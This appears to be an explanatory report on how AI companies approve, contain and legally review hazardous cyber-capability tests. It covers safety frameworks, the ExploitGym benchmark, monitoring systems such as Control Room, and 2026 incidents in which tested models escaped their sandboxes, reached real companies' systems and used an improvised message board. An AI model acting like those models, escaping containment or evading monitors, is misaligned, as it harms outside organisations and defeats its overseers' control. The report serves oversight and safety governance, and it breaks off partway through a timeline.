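# Internal governance and legal review of hazardous AI safety tests in companies

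## What a hazardous safety test is and what approving one involves

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results affect which models the companies release and what safeguards they add. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

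A hazardous AI safety test is one that could itself harm people or systems outside the test. Tests of hacking ability are the clearest example, because the model has to attack something and may not stop at the target the testers built for it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't aboard. Those people have no say in whether the test goes ahead.

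The subject became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two more reports followed within two weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins by the company's Claude models, and Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described models acting against real people and organisations during a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

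That August, an article in The Conversation called such tests "high-risk operations in themselves". If that is right, they should require authorisation, meaning that someone entitled to make the decision permits a test to run under stated conditions.

### How a test works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when its developers connect it to software that carries out actions. It can then run commands, read the results and try again over many steps, without anyone approving each one. Testers normally run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model can execute and its access to other systems. Some sandboxes are more isolated than others.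 OpenAI disabled internet access for only some tasks, and AISI deliberately left it on because a human attacker would have it too.

The task is often a capture-the-flag exercise. As Anthropic describes it, testers give the model a fictional scenario, hide a piece of text called the flag on another machine in the network, and tell the model to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it finds. Success is easy to score because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. It is harder to define the test's scope, meaning the systems and actions it allows, because the instruction leaves much of this open unless the testers also write down where the model must not go.

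A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations ("evaluation" is the industry's usual word for a test) in February 2025 with a benchmark called Cybench, which had 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Models attempt such tasks many times, and each attempt, or run, leaves a transcript, the stored record of the model's instructions, writing and actions. When Anthropic searched for problems in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to check, and the three cases it reported came from six of them. Approving a cyber test on that scale means approving so many attempts that something that happens once in twenty thousand runs will probably happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, the same traits that lead a model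 to act outside its scope.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

A released model has several protections, including classifiers. These are separate filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block, for example, attempts to write malware. In a test with reduced safeguards, the testers switch off some of these protections.

Companies test without safeguards mainly to measure what the model itself can do. If a filter stops an attack, the tester learns very little about the model, and the company still doesn't know how strong the filter needs to be. OpenAI explained in an August 2026 technical report that it runs cyber evaluations without its production classifiers to estimate a model's maximal capabilities and design safeguards to suit. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) finds another reason in Anthropic's policy. A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up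 the trained model, could retrain them to remove the safety features, so the company wants to know what the model could do without those features.

Both arguments are sound, but with reduced safeguards, safety depends mostly on containment. Anthropic acknowledges that its practice is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, and believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its July cases.

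Testers have also applied the measurement argument too broadly. It justifies removing a filter that would stop the model from attacking its assigned target, but it doesn't justify omitting a monitor that ends the run when it detects an action outside the scope. A model that solves the task as intended would score the same with or without the monitor. After the incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners for this kind of monitor, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes the institute has since made.

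"Safeguards off" can mean several things, too. Anthropic's models in July ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Companies also sometimes test "helpful-only" versions that lack this training. An approver needs to find out which protections are missing.

### Who can judge what

No single person in a company can see all of this, because different people know about the model, the system around it and the company's governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the risks that an internal auditor might examine by these levels. The model level covers dangerous capabilities and the validity of tests; the system level covers access controls, logging and incident response; and the governance level covers board oversight, safety committees and the routes for escalating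 a problem.

The research lead knows the model and can explain what the test measures and why the filters have to be off, but also wants the result, and so is a poor sole judge of whether the risk is worth taking. The security team can judge whether the sandbox is sealed, which shared services the model can reach, and how quickly someone could cut the connection. Lawyers can judge whether the owner of every system in scope has given permission, what the contract with an outside tester provides, and what the company would have to report if the test went wrong. Few lawyers could inspect a sandbox themselves, so they depend more than anyone on other people's descriptions.

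Senior people have to weigh these considerations against each other. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models' capabilities and the adequacy of safeguards and makes recommendations to executives, who decide. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. A chief executive can accept a risk on the company's behalf, or the delay that a refusal causes. A board can ask whether the company has a sound process and follows it, but it is badly placed to rule on individual tests because there are far too many.

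Outside testers bring independence, but they may also run the test in their own environment, which makes them responsible for part of the containment. How well they can judge the risk depends on what the company gives them. A tester who knows little about a new model, for example, can hardly say how strong the sandbox has to be. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a common scale for what testers are given, covering access to the model, information about it and time to work.

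Anthropic points out that companies test models before release because nobody yet knows what the models can do. Everyone who approves a test therefore has to estimate its risk without the information the test is meant to provide. It is probably sensible to assume the worst within reason, and AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit.

Decision rights are a written statement of who may start, pause, stop or restart an activity. Deciding who may start a test does not settle who may stop it, for example at night. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to clarify decision rights for incidents in which models misbehave, including who may pause or terminate the activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration.

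### Release, internal use and the test itself

A company can approve a model for public release, for use by its staff, or for a particular test. People easily confuse these approvals, but granting one leaves most questions about the others open.

Model release gets the most attention. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks, which sets capability thresholds and the decisions they trigger. After release, users, researchers and journalists can also see for themselves how the model behaves.

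Outsiders have no comparable information about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do or whether staff follow the stated safety protocols. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a related complaint from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes treating internal deployment as a separate decision, with a team of staff reporting on each case and a more independent board making the final decision.

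OpenAI made a decision of this kind in 2026. According to Transformer, an unreleased model posted its benchmark results publicly despite an instruction to keep them private. The company withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. The public never had access to it.

Approval of a test depends on yet another set of facts: which safeguards are off, what the network connects to, how many runs there will be, and who is watching. A model might be acceptable for staff to write code with behind the usual filters, but unacceptable in a capture-the-flag exercise with an open connection. The distinction matters most for models that will never go on sale. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check just before release would not have covered it.

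Tests can also stop and restart on their own timetable. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations of pre-release models after the July discoveries and later resumed them under new rules. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

Legislation has so far dealt mainly with release and internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in 2027, require developers to review their mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively ...", as quoted by Transformer. This wording does not make clear whether a week of hazardous tests counts as extensive internal use. Britain has no such law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal pre-release deployment, training and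 containment as one gap in the country's arrangements, and missing safety evidence before release as another. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

### Four questions for each case

Hazardous tests vary widely in technical detail, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each: who approved it, what people wrote down and lawyers reviewed beforehand, what records the company kept, and what the company called the activity.

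A useful answer to the question of who approved a test names a role rather than just "the company", shows that the person in that role was entitled to decide, and identifies who could have refused or stopped the run. Sometimes nobody made a fresh decision. AISI has acknowledged that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It now requires an active justification for internet access.

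Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, so that the model has this information. An approval document is for people and has to include more, such as which safeguards are off and what would end the test. The timing of legal review matters because a lawyer who first hears of a test after it has gone wrong can only deal with the consequences.

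Transcripts are the most obvious records, but they show only what a model did. To learn who allowed the run and what that person knew at the time, an investigator needs emails, approval forms, minutes and alert logs. Even transcripts help only if someone finds the right ones. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set, so it identified its fourth case, which dated from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside reviewer. Legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers and work done for them from compelled disclosure, can also keep part of the record from outsiders.

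The name given to a test affects whom people think to consult about it. In its first notice about Hugging Face, OpenAI described the same test as models "being internally tested on a benchmark" and as an evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI's technical report calls the testing "routine", and AISI uses the same word for its own. A lawyer asked to approve a routine benchmark has little reason to ask whose systems the model might reach, but would ask immediately if the request were to let a model practise attacks with its filters off, on a computer with a route to the internet.

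## The approval structures in published company safety frameworks

A company's safety framework is often the only account of its internal decisions that outsiders can read, so it is the first place to look for who may approve a hazardous test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first version of its own that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta.

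The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 that April. OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out what the company intends to do about severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds.

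### How OpenAI reaches a decision

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack given only a goal.

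When a new model may have crossed one of these thresholds, OpenAI's staff run evaluations and record the results in a capability report. A separate safeguards report covers the protections. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisory group also approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) behind the thresholds.

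Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. It records the results of the risk assessment in a Model Report and publishes details in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's launch. An investigator could learn a good deal from these documents about why the company thought a model fit to release, but probably much less about why someone started a particular test on a particular day.

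Lawyers' main role in this framework is to maintain it, and it does not require them to review a test before it runs. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the framework, and the general counsel is one of several officers who can propose a change. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU. OpenAI also promises continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk managers follow the framework.

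### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2025, Anthropic's policy left the final decision about a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around documents called Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a Risk Report assesses overall and marginal risk and gives the company's reasons for continuing with development and deployment. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's models add, given that competitors' models also exist. The new policy also provides for outside reviewers of these reports.

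Marginal risk is a tempting argument for a company that wants to proceed, because the company can concede that AI in general has become too dangerous and still conclude that its own next model makes little difference. At Anthropic, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, so this requirement gives people outside the company's management a veto.

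However, the veto depends on the type of argument the company makes, and a hazardous plan would not trigger it by itself. The February revision also rolled back Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, open to challenge, that a company has reduced the severe risks from a model to an acceptable level. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 2.0 of its framework, it said that "the appropriate corporate governance body" would review the safety case and that general release would follow only if that body approved. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that version 3.0 extended these reviews to large-scale internal rollouts of models that reach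 certain capability levels. Google (2026) names Launch Review as the forum that approves Google DeepMind's model releases. Launch Review presumably also reviews safety cases, at least before a release.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework added a section on governance. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but the new section thin, and criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability.

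### What the approvals cover

All of these decisions are about whether to keep developing a model, use it or release it. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", and OpenAI may then deploy it. The framework has no step for approving a test, with or without safeguards. Google DeepMind's safety-case reviews apply to general release and large-scale internal rollouts, so they don't cover capability tests. Anthropic's Risk Reports justify continued development and deployment.

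Approving development in a sense includes approving testing, since testing is part of development. But an approval that broad doesn't settle the conditions of any particular test, such as which filters the testers may switch off.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets some requirements that apply before a model is released. For a model at the High threshold in cybersecurity, it requires strong security controls during development. But it requires safeguards against misuse only for "external deployment", and safeguards against misalignment (a model acting in ways its developers did not intend) only for "large-scale internal deployment". A capture-the-flag exercise with the filters off does not clearly count as either kind of deployment. At the Critical threshold, the requirements extend to all development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified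 safeguards and security controls that would be adequate.

In the same table, published in April 2025, OpenAI warned that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and mitigate every other risk, but it tied the remedy to internal deployment. The likely reason appears in the framework's introduction, where OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. While that was true, testing a model without its filters must have seemed a low-risk way to learn something. It would not stay true indefinitely, and OpenAI was meant to use the framework to detect when it changed.

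The frameworks also address much larger harms than a test is likely to cause. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A break-in at one other company would normally fall far below both. A document about catastrophes can reasonably leave out smaller accidents, but the company then needs another document that covers them, especially when it has models practise break-ins as a precaution against catastrophe.

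The risk process in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also limited in scope. It applies to models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might get round oversight. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, like one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, seems to fall mostly outside it. For containment, the framework lists sandboxed execution and restricted outbound network access "by default" among the security measures under the heading of insider threats, but it does not identify who may grant exceptions to that default.

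These gaps all arise because a framework of this kind takes effect only when an evaluation shows that a model has reached a threshold. Before the evaluation, a Safety Advisory Group has no result to consider. The riskiest test of a new model may therefore be the first, when the company knows least about the model and its framework has not yet imposed any special conditions.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes treating internal deployment as a separate decision and making it conditional on prior evaluations. This would move the checkpoint earlier, which would be an improvement for the staff and systems that a new model might affect. But the checkpoint would not cover the evaluations themselves, which have to take place before it, and it would probably increase their number. Redefining internal deployment to include tests would not help, because the company would then have to evaluate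 a model before it could run any evaluation on it.

An approval rule for tests therefore has to be based on other evidence. The approver could look at how the model's predecessor behaved, require milder tests first, and ask how well the containment would hold if the model were much stronger than expected. A company could write these steps into its framework without waiting for a capability result.

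### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI's response to a model called Astra shows how its approval structure works under pressure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Axios reported that OpenAI also told the White House it would delay the release.

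OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, based on preliminary evidence. Press reports overstated this finding. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk.

The company did pause, but it paused several things at different times:

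- Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume.
- From 7 August, it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.
- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.)
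- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and the run was still on hold on 18 August.

OpenAI paused a large training run after a provisional Critical rating, and said the Hugging Face incident was the other cause. But according to Fortune, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also reports that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

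It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical threshold, but some of Astra's training and evaluation continued in environments that met the new requirements. OpenAI could argue that Astra had not been shown to be Critical, only that it might be. It could also argue that the halt applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that the new controls qualify.

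The first defence is weaker, because OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. The second is more plausible, because the controls were substantial and included isolated testing environments, restricted network access and monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra. But neither August post presents these controls as the Critical standard the framework refers to, so an outsider cannot check whether OpenAI met its own condition for continuing.

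It is also unclear who made the decision. Both posts use "we" throughout, and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee, although this was surely the sort of decision they are meant to handle. They may all have done exactly what the framework prescribes, but the public record of its most important use so far contains only a result and a list of measures, without the steps in between.

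The episode is encouraging for hazardous tests in one way, because OpenAI acted within a day of its conclusion and applied the measures to evaluations as well as to training and release. Before that summer, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. By 18 August it required monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has since promised a fuller protocol for such incidents. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

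The episode also shows a problem of order, because OpenAI introduced its strictest controls for Astra in response to evaluations that had already taken place without them. The finding was preliminary, so the company needed more tests to confirm it or rule it out. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. This seems right, because a long halt to testing would have left the company unable to find out whether a model it suspected of being dangerous actually was.

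### From stages to individual jobs

OpenAI has since begun to fill the gap, starting with training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

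One of the guidelines does concern a hazardous test. OpenAI recommends attacking its own sandboxes and research infrastructure with models taken from training runs, "subject to a safety analysis", to find weaknesses before a model exploits them. By November it was running such tests continuously. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the live internet and escape their security boundaries. Few tests need prior approval more than this one, because a model that unexpectedly succeeded would have escaped containment.

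The November post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Most capability tests happen during the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage would come too late for them.

Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced the same month, applies much more directly to the tests. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI now requires every research workload in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations, to be linked to an approved safety case. A researcher who starts a job receives an identification number for it. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from the job,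 and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to its model.

This is the first arrangement in any of these documents that makes a test depend on prior approval, and its great merit is that a researcher cannot simply forget about it. Its value depends on the safety cases. One case could presumably cover thousands of jobs, which is sensible if they really are similar. But a test of a new model with the filters off could also go ahead under a case written for a less hazardous test, unless the case specifies which models, safeguards and network connections it covers.

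A researcher who wants to run a dangerous test at OpenAI now needs an approved safety case, but Raj does not report who approves it or whether a lawyer sees it. OpenAI is also vague in its November post, where it writes that its determinations about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

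## The ExploitGym benchmark and what the word benchmark left out

The person who approves a hazardous test normally has to rely on someone else's description of it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Its paper is public, so we can compare what the test involved with what people called it.

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, introduced the benchmark in May 2026. The sixteen authors work at four academic institutions and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academics designed the benchmark, while the company authors commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

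### What the tasks involve

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is a working attack built on one. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks gives a model a program with a known flaw, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has to turn these into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. The flaws are real, but the developers had fixed all of them before the benchmark came out. Of the tasks, 520 come from ordinary open-source programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine used in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

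To succeed, a model must submit a flag that only a successful attack can reach. A second AI system then judges from the transcript whether the model used the flaw it was given or some shortcut. Experts labelled 58 transcripts by hand to test two such judges. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

With one attempt per task and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15. The researchers had switched off the target programs' standard defences for these runs. When they switched the defences on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

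The word "benchmark" probably makes most people think of an exam. A question-and-answer benchmark might ask a model multiple-choice questions about virology and count the correct answers. The model can only produce text, which the testers can keep private. ExploitGym also scores models, but they earn points by attacking working software, often over hundreds of steps. If one of those steps affects something outside the test, the testers can't undo the effect by deleting the transcript.

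Testers' mistakes also matter more in ExploitGym than in an ordinary exam, where a bad question makes the score slightly less accurate. An ExploitGym task with no solution gives a persistent model a reason to look for another way to the flag. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not have a solution for every task and that some might be impossible. OpenAI later found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm, before running a challenge, that a model could in principle solve it.

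### What the paper warned about

The paper's most relevant finding is that models often used a different flaw from the one they were assigned. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags this way, and Mythos Preview 69 of its 226. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it abandoned its assigned flaw as unusable and searched for entirely new ones. Wang and colleagues called this "an important capability signal in its own right". Several of them had seen a milder version a year earlier in *CyberGym* (2025), where models asked to reproduce one flaw sometimes triggered another by accident.

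The software developer Laurie Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, concludes that OpenAI co-wrote a paper "predicting exactly this behavior". In the cases the paper describes, however, the models abandoned the assigned flaw but still attacked the assigned target. A careful reader could have inferred that models treat the flag as the goal and the prescribed route as optional, and then asked what else they could reach, but that is far from predicting that they would attack another company.

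Wang and colleagues blocked all outside connections except a short list for installing software, partly for security and partly to stop models from looking up answers. Their ethics statement covers people who might misuse such capabilities and new flaws that the tests might uncover, but not a model that acts outside the test.

The ExploitGym paper also reports how much protection the testers gave up. With OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it made no progress towards an exploit. This supports OpenAI's reason for switching the filters off. It also means an approver could have learned from a published paper that the filters provided nearly all the protection.

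Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published a day after OpenAI's disclosure, argues that the capability was foreseeable. Several independent benchmarks, including ExploitGym, had shown that the best models could find flaws in real software and build attacks on realistic systems. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. It had also described a model that tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure after it was accidentally given an impossible challenge.

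Epoch AI concedes that the details would have been hard to predict, and its argument is about what the models were capable of, not how they would choose to act. Some evidence of how they would act was also available before OpenAI's disclosure. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin described models trying to get out of their sandboxes.

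If Epoch AI is right, and its evidence is strong, companies should have changed how they ran the benchmarks once the scores suggested that the models had become dangerous. Repeating the same test on a stronger model was then riskier, but companies still called it running a benchmark.

### Benchmark, routine, exercise, simulation

A reviewer who reads "benchmark" learns that the tasks are fixed and that the score can be compared with other models' scores. The word doesn't indicate whether the model will answer questions or take actions, or what it will have access to.

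Even the name of a particular benchmark leaves much of the set-up unspecified. Unlike the published version of ExploitGym, OpenAI's internal version was scored without checking whether the model had used the assigned flaw. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The published experiments made one attempt per task, whereas METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Approval of the published test would not have covered experiments of that size.

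OpenAI and AISI both use the word "routine" in accounts of their own tests, and OpenAI (2026) also called AISI's test a "routine cyber evaluation". The testing company Irregular, in whose environment Anthropic's incidents took place, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it "routinely" runs evaluations to assess deployment risk. The word implies that the organisation has done this before, and a reviewer will probably assume that it went well. But the model is new each time, so a familiar procedure can become dangerous even if nobody changes it.

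"Exercise" and "simulation" suggest that nobody outside is involved, because they describe a test's intended target but not what else the agents can reach. AISI accurately described its test networks as "controlled, simulated networks", but the agents attacking them also had live internet access. Anthropic concedes that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real.

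The same words can mislead a model. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so when Claude reached real companies' systems, it initially treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Approval documents would benefit from the same rule, because an instruction such as "stop the run if it contacts an outside address" is still useful if the network turns out not to be simulated.

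"Benchmark" is still an accurate word, because ExploitGym produces scores that other people can check and compare. Without such scores, Epoch AI could not have made its argument, and companies would have to judge their models' abilities from impressions.

The companies publicly disclosed the reduced safeguards, which the ExploitGym paper mentions on its first page. OpenAI said in its first notice that it had reduced the models' refusals and removed the production classifiers, and that the test environment had a route for installing packages. Anthropic was similarly open about its own tests. These public statements came after the event, and the internal requests beforehand may have contained more or less detail.

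Voss relays another defence, that removing a car's brakes for a crash test does not make the crash a crime. This is a fair point about reduced safeguards. But someone asked to approve a "vehicle benchmark" rather than a crash test might not realise that there will be a crash, and so might not ask whether the track is closed.

### One request described in two ways

Suppose a researcher at an AI company asks to "run a cyber benchmark on a new checkpoint" (a saved version of a model, often from partway through training). The request would probably go to the head of the evaluation team and whoever allocates computing time. They would ask how much the run will cost and whether the results can be compared with the previous model's. Nobody would think to call a lawyer, and the security team might never hear about it.

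Now suppose the researcher describes the same test by its features. An unreleased model will make 20,000 attempts to break into copies of real software, with its misuse filters off. It can run any command inside its sandbox. The sandbox has no direct internet connection, but it can reach a server that supplies software packages, and that server is connected to the internet. Other research jobs use the same login for the server. Nobody will watch the test over the weekend, and an automated scorer will process the results on Monday.

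| Feature of the test | Who should see the request | What they would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters off | Research lead, safety staff | Does the measurement need this, and which protections can stay on? |
| Model can run any command | Security team | What could it do from here if it were much stronger than expected? |
| Indirect route to the internet | Security team, operators of the package server | What can the server reach, and who can cut it off? |
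| Real systems within reach by that route | Lawyers | Who owns them, and has anyone given permission? |
| 20,000 attempts | Executive who accepts the risk | How often would a rare failure happen across the whole batch? |
| Shared login | Operators of the package server, owners of the other jobs | What could the model do with it, and could we tell which job had done it? |
| Nobody watching | Incident-response staff | Who receives an alert, and may that person stop the run? |

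Nobody has given the permission the lawyers asked about, because nobody intends the model to go there. The approval therefore depends entirely on containment, and the lawyers would not have learned that from the shorter request.

The company Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, a batch of 20,000 attempts would produce two incidents on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 86% if the attempts were independent. They may not be, because the agents in OpenAI's July runs found ways to share what they learned.

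The invented set-up is plausible. OpenAI reports that many of its research workloads used the same credential for the package service until early July, when it began removing the credential from new workloads.

Companies have started to describe tests more in this way. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk external tests, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review also covers isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting, with its customers, the set-up and assumptions of each challenge. Anthropic applies its new practices to any organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. That trigger is sensible because it depends on facts about the model and the test, so an organisation can't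 avoid it by giving the test a milder name.

Fuller descriptions would slow testing down. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and seven sets of reviewers could easily use up that time. A company could approve a set-up once and then review only what has changed since. It would have to count a more capable model as a change, though, or reviewers could approve a test without considering what the new model can do.

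A description can also be wrong. Anthropic believed that its test environments had no internet access, so a form listing their features would have repeated the error, and every reviewer would have relied on that form. This is presumably why Anthropic now wants someone to verify the configuration before each evaluation begins. OpenAI, by contrast, knew about the package route and had set it up deliberately, so an accurate description would have given a reviewer something to question before the test started.

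## OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation: who could stop it and who knew

In July 2026, OpenAI models working on ExploitGym left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had already seen several signs of trouble, starting in May. Each sign was a chance to stop the models or warn someone who could.

The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, which supports the following timeline.

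| Date (2026) | Event | Who acted, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff see an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team, which OpenAI does not identify |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
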